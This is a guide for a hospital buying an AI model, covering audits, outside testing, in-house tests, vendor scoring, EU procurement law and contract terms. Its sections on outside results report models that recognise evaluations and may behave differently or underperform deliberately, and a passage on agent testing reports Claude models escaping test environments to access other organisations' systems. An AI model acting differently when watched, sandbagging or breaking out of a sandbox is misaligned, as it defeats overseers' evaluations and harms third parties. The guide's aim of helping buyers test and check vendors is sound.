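The accord makes it easier for customers to ask for audit findings, because a provider that has already promised to pay an auditor no longer counts the cost of the audit when deciding whether to share them. It weighs only the cost of a confidentiality agreement, roughly $5,000, and the harm that disclosure might do. On the figures used earlier, a $2 million customer puts $50,000 at stake, so the provider would gain from sharing a summary if it expected that harm to be below $45,000.

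How much disclosure harms a provider depends on what the auditor finds. Providers will readily share favourable reports but may withhold damaging ones, so buyers who wait for the reports will mostly see good ones. Buyers should ask for a commitment in January, while neither side knows the result. The provider could promise a summary of the scope, the conclusions and any serious unresolved problem, with security details removed. It can name the auditor and describe the planned scope immediately.

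Like the California and New York laws, the accord deals mainly with severe risks, so even a full report might be of little use to the hospital.

The reports could also vary widely in rigour, even between companies that keep the same promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might audit controls that it helped to design. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter standards, but Wheeler (2026), who doesn't run one, makes a similar criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

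The case for rules is partly about price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If one firm charges $100,000 to review a provider's paperwork and another charges $400,000 to test its models as well, the provider could hire either one and say that it had hired an outside auditor.

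The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a European effort, is an even looser promise. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported that month in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A buyer can still use the promise by asking a signatory whether it considers outside testing appropriate for the model on offer and, if not, why not.

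### Questions to ask about any outside test

A provider can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they had two days with an early version and found nothing useful. Six questions will usually reveal this:

| Question | An answer that supports the test | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the testers have? | The model with and without its safeguards, plus its written reasoning | They used the public product, so filters may have hidden the model's own behaviour |
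| How long did they have? | Several weeks, with time to follow up surprises | They had a few days, so finding nothing means little |
| Which version did they test? | The version on the quote, with its settings | They tested an earlier version, and the provider can't list what changed |
| Could they publish freely? | Yes, after the provider checked for factual errors and security risks | The provider had to approve the text |
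| Who paid, and for what? | A fee agreed in advance that didn't depend on the result | The testers hope for repeat work from the provider |
| What did the provider withhold? | A list of refused requests and removed findings | "Nothing material", with no list |

The hospital should also ask the testers the last question, if the provider allows it, because they know what they asked for and didn't get.

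METR disclosed in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. A reader can still use the measurements in a report like that, but shouldn't conclude much from an absence of criticism.

Testers need to settle their right to publish before they begin. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The system scored 3.9 million children, and the auditors found that in practice it detected poverty. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never published. Six years later, they could describe the findings but could not name the country.

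#### A system card that cites an outside evaluator

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a passage on testing by Apollo Research. A hurried buyer could write "tested by Apollo" on the form and award the points.

The version Apollo tested and the time it had should make the buyer cautious. Apollo worked with early versions of the model, the first of which it received in late January, less than two weeks before the release on February 5. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. However, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real conduct without substantial new experiments. It had no time for those and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this and told readers not to count the testing as evidence in either direction.

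The hospital should therefore record "Apollo: no result". It has no reason to mark Anthropic down for the passage, since many providers would have been less frank. But it should ask whether anyone outside the company has since tested the released version and, if so, ask the other questions about that test.

### Why outside results can mislead

#### Models that recognise tests

Apollo's difficulty has become common. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases in a test, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The company said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's November article "Claude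 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior".

The 96% figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in actual use, though it doesn't show that suspicion changed how the model behaved. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times and it exceeds its permissions in 10 runs, a rate of 1%. If it suspected a test in 960 runs and misbehaved in 4 of those, it misbehaved in 6 of the other 40, or 15%. Those 40 runs might have involved harder tasks, but a buyer would still want to know about them and should ask for separate results for runs with and without signs of suspicion.

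A model's ability to recognise a test affects some results much less than others. Recognising a test won't help a model answer more insulin questions correctly, but it could lead the model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or to be unusually careful with permissions. The hospital can therefore trust an accuracy score more than a claim that an agent never exceeds its permissions.

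#### Results that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access again, so an evaluation's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds.

A buyer can do this itself by noting beside each result which changes would invalidate it. For the hospital, "2 harmful answers in 1,500" would no longer apply if the vendor changed the model version or the filter, but would still apply if it changed only the button colours.

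#### Too few evaluators

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 UK government study that counted 524 firms in the country selling AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. But only a few evaluators anywhere get early or privileged access to frontier models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell's own firm, Eticas, did several of them.

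Local tests matter because a model that does well in one setting may not do well in another. Three academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition systems did much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. A buyer in Nairobi or Dhaka may find that nobody has tested a model in its users' language, even if the provider sends many reports.

Because there are few developers, an evaluator can depend heavily on each one for income. An evaluator that earned equal fees from each of the accord's six signatories would lose about 17% of its income if it offended one of them and lost its business. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which would avoid part of this problem. It still needs their permission to test a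 model before release or read internal documents, and a company can withdraw that permission without giving a reason.

#### The dispute over METR at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on the developer's staff to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

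The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press gave both accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks".

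A buyer can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets and may reasonably limit how staff share them, even with a trusted evaluator. But employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. A buyer should ask the provider whether evaluators can interview staff without a manager present, and whether a written rule protects staff who answer honestly.

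### Tests a buyer can run alone

Outside evaluators almost never test the product a buyer will use. METR and the UK institute are unlikely to see the hospital's assistant, but the hospital can test it without anyone's confidential information.

The hospital could start with 200 questions that nurses have asked, with patients' details removed. A pharmacist would write the correct answers and the marking rules. Real questions are better than invented ones because they have the misspellings and omissions that cause mistakes, and they are harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. The hospital should keep the questions off the web and check that the vendor won't use them for training.

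If marking takes two minutes per answer, the whole set takes under seven hours and costs about $530 at $80 an hour. The UK AI Security Institute offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, but a spreadsheet is enough for a set this small.

The hospital gets more value from its questions by reusing them to compare versions of the assistant. Suppose the old version answers 188 of the 200 correctly and a new version answers 178. The drop from 94% to 89% could be due to chance, so the hospital looks only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. There are 18 of these, and the new version got 14 of them wrong. If the versions were equally good, the 18 errors should be split about evenly between them, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. The hospital therefore has good reason to ask the vendor what changed, and it can send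 the 14 new errors as examples.

An agent that can take actions needs a different test. The buyer can connect it to dummy accounts and plant a file it shouldn't open or an email telling it to send records elsewhere. This test environment must be closed off. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A hospital's IT department is unlikely to build a safer test environment than Anthropic did, so it should begin with an agent that has no internet connection.

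Some tests need the provider's permission. GSA's clause gives federal agencies the right to run their own benchmarks, but a private buyer's contract may forbid automated testing. A provider may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of forbidden questions. An email from the provider approving the test and listing the dates and account names prevents this.

A buyer can't use its own tests to check how well the provider guards the model against theft, or what the provider's staff do with more powerful models. It also shouldn't test whether the model can help with biological weapons, because such tests take rare expertise and could produce dangerous material. For these questions it has to rely on the provider and outside evaluators.

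After launch, a buyer can use its own records to find problems that tests would miss. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, found candidates for employers through TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform that isn't a foundation model. The vendor didn't disclose how the platform matched and ranked candidates. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the results anyway, using about 497,000 of the agency's records from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate, just below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning sign.

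The audit could not establish how much of the gap was due to the software and how much to the staff, because the agency had kept no record of which candidates each search left out or why staff chose particular search terms. The hospital can avoid this problem by logging, from the first day, each question and answer, the passages the assistant retrieved and the configuration in use.

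## Comparing and scoring the answers

One vendor might answer the hospital's nine questions with a page of test results, another with a brochure and a third with a half-empty form. The hospital then has to compare these answers and, if it is a public body, justify its choice to the losing bidders. Forms that vendors have already completed for other buyers give a fair idea of what to expect.

### What vendors write when a buyer asks

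Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed copies of the GovAI FactSheet, the 23-question form that Polimorphic filled in. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers on four subjects, using a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. A vendor got 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specifics.

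Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got top marks on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One of them wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. No vendor got top marks on performance, which required stating the results, the method, who did the testing and when the vendor repeats it.

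Two of the sheets came from vendors of chatbots for office staff. One vendor claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and scored 1. The other reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% and scored 2. Only the second vendor gave a figure that anyone could check, though a hurried buyer might prefer the first product.

These marks measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a good product would also get a 1 if its vendor filled in the form carelessly. The vendors had chosen to take part in the coalition, and others may disclose even less. Most of the participating vendors sell applications and do not develop foundation models, so the study is better evidence of what a buyer will hear from intermediaries than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

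The interviewees gave several reasons for the thin answers. Some vendors saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Others worried about competitors. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* warns vendors that their answers may become public, and one vendor expected that a rival could get its answers through a freedom-of-information request. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors that build on another company's model often didn't have the information. Some agencies weren't looking for technical detail either. A city finance specialist reported caring only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

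The hospital already deals with most of these problems in its request by asking for numbers, allowing confidential answers and having vendors forward the questions they can't answer.

### How US cities judge the answers

Better answers help only if someone can interpret them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about how the cities buy AI. In one city, ten employees each scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations.

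A city could easily add documentation to a scorecard like that, but its staff might not know how to score it. A privacy manager in another city asked how her department could tell whether a reported statistic was good. Vendors tested their products on their own private data, so their figures weren't comparable. One team bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with the vendor.

The reviewers' authority also mattered. When a vendor told Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, that basic performance figures were "proprietary", she refused to buy. Her city required AI reviews, and its policy classed "proprietary" as an unacceptable answer. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

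Scorecards also don't cover most of the AI that cities acquire. Johnson and colleagues found that cities usually get it through free accounts, purchasing cards, donations or another government's contract, with no competing bids to score. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which they can use to ask the seller of a $20 subscription a few minimum questions. The interviews mostly covered large cities and ended in June 2024, only three months after the FactSheet came out, so practice may have changed since.

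### Pass or fail, points, or a conversation

A *pass-or-fail* rule, like the one in Rebecca's city, is the simplest design. The fact-sheet condition that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would also be pass-or-fail. Under such a rule, a low price can't make up for a missing document, and staff don't have to argue about marks.

The buyer has to set the passing standard carefully. If answering every question were enough, the 18 vendors that named a performance measure without giving a number would pass on performance. Requiring top marks on performance would fail all 39 vendors. If the buyer required at least one performance result, 18 of the 39 (46%) would pass. With three typical bidders, there would be a 16% chance that none pass and a 56% chance that at most one does. Vendors would probably try harder if a contract depended on it, but the buyer should check during its market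 inquiry whether enough of them can pass.

A *weighted score* gives documentation a share of the total points. This keeps more bidders in the competition and rewards those that exceed the minimum. However, a vendor with almost no evidence can still win on price.

The third design is *follow-up dialogue*, which Kuehnert and colleagues favour. They advise agencies to use the FactSheet to start a conversation and not to rely on it for technical evaluation. One vendor, asked when its product works badly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". A buyer can reply by describing its own use and asking for test results for that use. Dialogue can also make vendors more honest. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave the best answers it could, though imperfect ones, because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't suspect a trap.

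A 90-minute call with each of three bidders would cost the hospital $1,080, with three staff on each call at $80 an hour. A bigger drawback is that calls favor good salespeople and existing suppliers. The hospital can limit this by sending its follow-up questions in writing, with the same deadline for everyone, and scoring only the written replies.

techbetter's *New research*, by one of the study's co-authors, goes further and argues that these documents are tools for building trust and should not serve as quality assessment. That is a good reason not to score the form by itself. But a buyer with several bidders has to rank them, and if evidence earns no points, the ranking will depend on the price and the demonstration. The hospital would do best to combine the designs by rejecting bids that lack a few essentials, asking follow-up questions about the rest, and then scoring the evidence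 it has received.

### A rubric that rewards evidence

The hospital can use the same five marks for every question it scores:

| Mark | What the bidder supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or an assurance without facts | "Industry-leading accuracy" |
| 1 | A plain statement of what it doesn't know | "We haven't tested insulin questions" |
| 2 | A result without enough detail to check it | "95% accurate in internal testing" |
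| 3 | A result with the product version, number of tests and marking rules | 950 of 1,000 correct, with the rules attached |
| 4 | The same, confirmed by someone else | An outside tester's report, or the hospital's own repeat of the test |

A vendor that has tested nothing scores higher for admitting it than for writing a confident paragraph. It scores higher still if it runs a test, even if the result is disappointing, because these marks are only for evidence. The hospital scores the result separately, under how well the product works.

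The hospital should score only some of the fields in the request. It can make the configuration record and the permitted uses pass-or-fail, because it can't interpret the other answers without them. It scores accuracy, harm, known failures, safeguards and changes, for a maximum of 20 points. The top mark gives credit for outside testing. The hospital doesn't score the number of incidents, because a vendor that looks carefully will find more, but it asks about them in the follow-up.

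Suppose bidder A gives bare percentages for accuracy, safeguards and changes, and assurances for the other two. It scores 6 out of 20 points, or 0.30. Bidder B provides an outside tester's report on accuracy, harm and safeguards, and its own detailed results for the other two. It scores 18 points, or 0.90.

### How much weight documentation needs

Bidder A charges $200,000 and B charges $250,000. The hospital scores price by dividing the lowest bid by each bid, so A gets 1.00 and B gets 0.80. After the demonstrations, it gives A 0.85 for function and B 0.88. Price and function count equally, so A averages 0.925 and B 0.84.

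The winner depends on how much weight the hospital gives to documentation:

| Weight of documentation | A's total | B's total | Winner | Price at which B would tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.894 | 0.843 | A | About $220,500 |
| 12.4% | 0.847 | 0.847 | Tie | About $250,000 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.852 | B | About $298,500 |
| 40% | 0.675 | 0.864 | B | About $1.18 million |

At 20%, for example, A's total is 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.800. The hospital finds the weight at which the order flips by dividing A's lead on price and function by the sum of that lead and B's lead on documentation: 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.60) = 12.4%.

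A 5% weight makes almost no difference here. Even if A had sent no documentation and B had got full marks, A would still have won by 0.879 to 0.848. The hospital would have made every bidder answer questions that couldn't affect the result. Vendors can do this calculation too, and they will spend their time on the price instead.

A 40% weight is too high for most purchases, since B could charge almost six times as much as A and still win. The last column of the table suggests a better way to choose. The hospital asks how much extra it would pay for B's evidence and picks the weight that matches. If its limit is about $50,000, it needs a weight of roughly 12.4%. If wrong answers could injure patients, it may well be willing to pay nearly $100,000 more, which points to 20%. (B's slightly better function accounts for a small part of these sums.)

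The right weight also depends on how far apart the bidders' documentation scores are. If B had scored 0.50 on documentation instead of 0.90, the order would not have flipped until the weight reached 29.8%. Scores may well be this close, since none of the 39 FactSheets got top marks on performance. The hospital should test its weights on old or invented bids before it publishes the tender. It can also set a minimum documentation score. A minimum of 0.40 would exclude A at any weight, but the hospital would have to start again if no bidder reached it.

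### What EU law lets a public buyer score

Private companies can choose any criteria, but public buyers have to follow procurement law. *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers most large public contracts in the EU, requires award criteria to be "linked to the subject-matter" of the contract. The directive defines that link fairly broadly, so criteria can cover how a supplier makes a product as well as the product itself.

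A public hospital can therefore give points for tests of the assistant it is buying, and probably for evidence about how the provider trained the underlying model. It would struggle to justify points for the provider's conduct with models that aren't part of the purchase. It is less clear whether the hospital can give points for a safety framework that covers all of a provider's models. Those points would be easier to justify if the hospital asked how the provider had applied the framework to the model on offer.

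The Directive also separates a bidder's general ability to do the work from the merits of its bid. Buyers can set conditions for taking part, such as relevant experience, as long as these are proportionate to the contract. A certificate for how a company manages AI, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, usually fits better among these conditions than among the award criteria, where test results for the assistant belong.

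#### Equivalent certificates

A buyer that asks for a certificate from a particular body must accept certificates from equivalent bodies. If a bidder couldn't get any suitable certificate in time, through no fault of its own, the buyer must accept other appropriate proof, such as a technical file from the manufacturer. The bidder must still prove that its product meets the requirement. It is less clear whether a bidder can rely on this exception if it could have got the certificate but thought it too expensive.

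These rules make it risky to demand a new private scheme by name. When a buyer requires a certificate or test report as proof, the Directive refers to one from an accredited body, but AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1. A buyer could instead treat AIUC-1 as a *label*, but the Directive allows buyers to require a label only if, among other conditions, its owner developed it through an open process in which government bodies, consumers and other interested groups could take part. The hospital can avoid the question of whether AIUC-1 qualifies by describing the evidence it wants: "results of outside tests for invented answers, repeated at least every three months; AIUC-1 or equivalent evidence accepted".

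The same approach works for SOC 2 reports, which accounting firms issue. The hospital could ask for "a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or equivalent evidence" and list the controls it cares about, so that bidders know what "equivalent" means.

#### Questions after the deadline

Unless national law forbids it, a public buyer can ask a bidder to supply a missing document or clarify an answer, provided it treats all bidders equally. It should therefore give every bidder that left out a test report the same chance to send one.

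The Directive has two procedures that allow more discussion: the *competitive procedure with negotiation*, in which bidders can improve their offers, and *competitive dialogue*, in which the buyer and bidders work out a solution together before final bids. Buyers can use them when, for example, a ready-made product would need adapting, as is often true of an assistant built around a hospital's own protocols. But the minimum requirements and award criteria stay fixed during a negotiation. EU buyers also have to publish the weights, or a range for each, with the tender. A hospital that set a weight of 5% could not raise it to 20% after receiving bids from A and B in order to get the result it wanted.

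Many public buyers give documentation no weight. Under the existing rules, more than 60% of public contracts could go to the cheapest offer, according to ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a press release from an environmental group. When a buyer awards on price alone, pass-or-fail is the only one of the three designs that can affect who wins, because the buyer can still make documents a minimum requirement.

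In September 2026, the European Commission announced a draft regulation that would give buyers more freedom to negotiate and put more emphasis on quality (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*). It would replace three existing directives (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes overhaul of public procurement rules with €650m savings predicted*, 2026). The proposal was still with the EU's lawmakers in late October (FSFE, *Public Procurement Act*, 2026), so buyers planning a tender now should work from the 2014 Directive.

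### Polished writing

A vendor can use a language model to write fluent answers to all nine questions in a minute, so good prose is very weak evidence of good testing. For each mark, the hospital's scorers should write down the fact that justifies it, such as "950 of 1,000 correct, marking rules attached". If they can't find one, the mark is 0. Two people should score the answers separately, without seeing the prices, and then discuss where their marks differ.

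The hospital can also pick one figure at random from the leading bid and ask for the individual test results behind it within two days. A vendor that ran the test should have them on file. Bidders have another reason to be careful in the EU, where a public buyer can exclude a company that negligently provides misleading information likely to affect the award.

Buyers could learn a lot by comparing a vendor's claims with the product's record a year later and telling other buyers what they found. Few seem to do this. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the federal agencies it reviewed weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials at four of them said agency policy didn't require them to.

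### Small suppliers

Large vendors can afford outside tests, so a rubric that gives its top mark for outside confirmation could shut out a ten-person company with a better product. The hospital can fix much of this by testing the finalists itself. Marking the answers to its 200 nurses' questions costs about $530 per bidder, or roughly $1,600 for three. The small company could then earn the top mark for accuracy without paying a tester, and the hospital could compare the bidders' results.

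Asking for less also helps. The hospital might score five questions for a product that nurses will use every day, but only two for a trial on one ward. A small vendor can answer questions about the model with the model provider's published documents, and spend its time testing what it has added.

### Candour about failures

Buyers can easily punish the most honest bidder. Suppose B discloses that its assistant does badly on blood thinners, and the hospital cuts its function score from 0.88 to 0.70. With documentation weighted at 20%, B's total falls from 0.852 to 0.780, and A wins with 0.800. But A never reported its results for blood thinners, and its assistant may do worse on them.

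The best remedy is to test both products on the same blood-thinner questions. If the hospital can't do that, it should state in the tender that it will treat a missing result as a bad one. With the same deduction of 0.18, A's function score falls to 0.67 and its total to 0.728, so B wins again. The hospital's request for the five most common kinds of wrong answer also helps, because every bidder then has to list some failures.

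A disclosed weakness is often easy to work around. In Johnson and colleagues' study, one vendor told a city under which conditions its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to rule out using them in those conditions. Similarly, the hospital could buy B's assistant and have it send questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist.

Vendors will also be more candid if they know who will read their answers. Under the EU Directive, a losing bidder can ask for the relative advantages of the winning bid, but the buyer can withhold details that would harm the winner's legitimate commercial interests. The hospital should explain this in the tender and let bidders mark which test results they consider sensitive, because a vendor that expects a rival to see its failures will probably report fewer of them.

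## Contract terms that keep the documentation accurate and current

Suppose the hospital chooses bidder B, whose evidence earned 18 of the 20 documentation points. If B replaces the foundation model three months later, much of that evidence will describe a product the hospital no longer uses. The contract therefore has to require B to supply the documents as part of the sale and update them when the product changes. Such terms are probably rare, judging by the state contracts that the Federation of American Scientists studied.

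### Why a published card usually binds nobody

A model card mostly reports past tests. The provider states how a model scored in June, but doesn't promise that customers will get the same results in December. The provider's standard terms usually disclaim any promise a customer might read into the card.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the outputs are accurate. The agreement includes the usage policy and the price page but does not list a system card, and it replaces all other understandings about the service. A buyer therefore gets no contractual right from a salesperson's email that attaches a safety report and says the results still hold. The buyer might have a claim for misrepresentation, but that depends on local law and would be expensive to pursue.

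In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", a term that includes documentation it "otherwise makes publicly available". A customer could argue that this covers a public system card. OpenAI could reply that the card's test scores describe the tests, not the service, and that the agreement does not guarantee accurate outputs.

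A buyer can settle that argument before signing by naming the card in the order form, which takes priority over the rest of the agreement. Naming it in the buyer's own purchase order would have no effect, because the agreement voids purchase-order terms.

### The standard terms, and what a large buyer changed

OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the newer terms, lists the same limit on what a customer can recover. GSA approved OpenAI's version for US government customers in April 2026.

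| Subject | Anthropic, commercial | OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, approved by GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None; "as is" | Matches the documentation in all material respects | Same |
| Most a customer can usually recover | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Same | Same, with exceptions such as fraud and injury through negligence |
| Reductions in the service | No notice period in the main terms | Notice, then five business days to decide whether to leave | Government must consent; refund if a service ends |
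| Changes to the terms | Take effect 30 days after posting | At least 30 days' notice if material | Both sides must sign material changes |
| Provider's right to end the contract | 30 days' notice, without a reason | Mainly after a breach that the customer doesn't fix | Subject to the federal disputes process |

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, a customer that leaves after a bad update must immediately pay any unpaid minimum commitment, unless it terminates for cause. A company that had committed to $2 million and paid half might owe the other $1 million. The government version of the terms omits the sentence requiring this payment.

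The government version is useful evidence of what OpenAI will change, but it doesn't show how much bargaining mattered. OpenAI explains in its addendum that some of its ordinary terms conflict with procurement law. It conceded refunds and consent to changes, but left its documentation warranty unchanged and its liability cap nearly unchanged. A private buyer could reasonably ask for the same refund, which costs OpenAI nothing unless OpenAI withdraws a service.

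Google promises longer notice. A term in Google Cloud agreements, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts*, requires Google to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, and 36 months for a "Key Service". However, Google doesn't have to give this notice if it substitutes something "materially similar", and it could argue that a newer Gemini model qualifies. Google Cloud says its deprecation policy also excludes anything not yet in general release. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows.

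None of these agreements states how much a customer must spend before the provider will negotiate. The first practical threshold is getting a signed document, because OpenAI's changes to its 2025 agreement generally don't apply to order forms that both sides signed earlier. Customers who ordered through a web page don't have that protection. Based on the figures used earlier, a company spending $2 million a year could probably get a signed page that names existing documents, and perhaps a promise to update them. A customer would probably have to be much larger to get the liability cap raised. The hospital, with $250,000 to spend, should do most of its negotiating with its vendor.

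### Making the documents binding

The hospital can do this in one paragraph:

> Schedule A is the configuration record. Schedule B contains the safety documents, each with its version and date. The supplier confirms that on the date of signature every document it wrote is accurate and complete in all material respects for the configuration in Schedule A. Delivering these documents and their updates on time is a material requirement. The customer may withhold 10% of the quarterly fee while any document is more than ten business days late.

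Dating the vendor's confirmation of a score protects both the vendor and the hospital. tianpan.co describes a model card from March with a score of 92%. By December the vendor has retrained the model twice and nobody can reproduce the score, but the contract still refers to it. If the vendor confirms only that the score was accurate in March, it isn't guaranteeing 92% forever, and the hospital still gets the December figure because the vendor has a separate duty to send updates.

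OpenAI already accepts this structure for certificates. In an addendum for its FedRAMP service, it states which accreditations it holds on the day of signing and promises to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep them.

Withholding 10% of the fee would cost the vendor $6,250 a quarter. Marking 600 test answers costs about $1,600, so the vendor would usually lose more by being late than by repeating the test. The contract has to expressly state the right to withhold, because Anthropic and OpenAI can suspend customers who don't pay, and a vendor's terms may well be similar.

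The vendor will object, fairly, that it can't vouch for a system card someone else wrote. The hospital can instead ask it to confirm that the card is the latest one the provider has published for that exact model. The hospital should also leave the list of known failures out of the accuracy promise, or the vendor's lawyers may cut the list to almost nothing.

### The EU's model clauses

For the rest of the contract, the best general template is the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI. A community of practice supported by the European Commission wrote them for public bodies and revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. They are voluntary, and private buyers can borrow them. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers others.

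The full version makes the supplier responsible for risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for use, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The parties describe their system in annexes, where the hospital could put its configuration record and the answers to its nine questions. The drafters left payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so the hospital has to add its own right to withhold payment there.

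The clauses suit the vendor's assistant much better than the model underneath it. They are written for a system with an intended purpose, but a foundation model has thousands of uses. The duties about data require knowledge of how the system was trained, which a vendor like Polimorphic doesn't have. The clauses also bind only the supplier that signs, which usually isn't the model's provider.

The hospital can deal with most of this by defining "the AI system" as the assistant for adult medication protocols and listing the provider's documents in a separate schedule. It should also choose its own trigger for updates, such as "any change to Schedule A", because the AI Act's term, "substantial modification", might not cover a new model version that does worse on blood thinners.

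### The terms one by one

The sample wording below is for the hospital's contract with its vendor. A company that buys directly from the provider can use most of it too. A lawyer should adapt it to local law.

#### Updated documents

> Before a changed version reaches the customer's users, the supplier will deliver a new Schedule A, a list of changes, and test results from before and after the change.

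Vendors that release small changes every week will say they can't repeat every test each time. The hospital can accept a short summary for changes to the screen layout but insist on full test results whenever the model, instructions, filter or search settings change.

#### Advance notice of changes

> The supplier will give 60 days' notice before withdrawing or replacing a model, and 14 days' notice of any other change to Schedule A.

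According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The main commercial terms don't include that figure, so a direct customer should have it written into a signed order. The provider will want to fix security holes without waiting, so the buyer can allow urgent fixes immediately and require an explanation within two business days.

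#### Overlap with the successor

> The customer may use the current model and its proposed successor side by side for at least 45 days.

The provider will probably object that the overlap takes up computing capacity, which is also Anthropic's stated reason for retiring old models. But a test of 200 questions uses very little, so the buyer can accept a low traffic limit. Zava suggests asking when the overlap starts and which endpoint (network address) the buyer's team can call. Otherwise, the overlap could start before anyone at the hospital has access.

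#### Incident notice

> The supplier will report within 72 hours any wrong answer or failed safeguard that injured someone or could have, and will send its findings within 30 days.

The main text of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements doesn't require either company to report harmful answers. A provider with millions of users will reply that it can't investigate every harmful answer or reveal other customers' problems. The vendor can still report every incident involving its own product. The hospital could settle for having the provider report faults that affect the same model version, with customers' names removed.

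#### Attestations and audit reports

> The supplier will send each renewed certificate and full audit report, including exceptions, within 30 days of issue. It will report any lapse within ten business days.

Security reports are easy to get. OpenAI supplies its latest ones once a year on written request, and Anthropic keeps its reports in an online trust centre. The sample wording also requires the supplier to send reports automatically and warn the buyer if a certificate lapses. A supplier can't promise that an independent auditor will approve it, so the fallback is to require reasonable efforts to renew the certificate and let the buyer leave without penalty if renewal fails. A buyer can add "a summary of any outside audit of safety controls" to cover the audits that six companies promised under the White House accord.

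#### Permission to test

> The customer may run automated tests, including attempts to get past safeguards, from the accounts in Schedule C. It may publish the results after giving the supplier ten business days to correct errors.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement says customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A hospital that sent 500 forbidden questions to measure how often the filter failed could easily break that rule, and would then also lose its protection against claims for indirect losses. Neither company's main terms expressly forbid publishing benchmark results, but OpenAI's customers need written permission to make public statements about their relationship with the company, and a published test might count as one.

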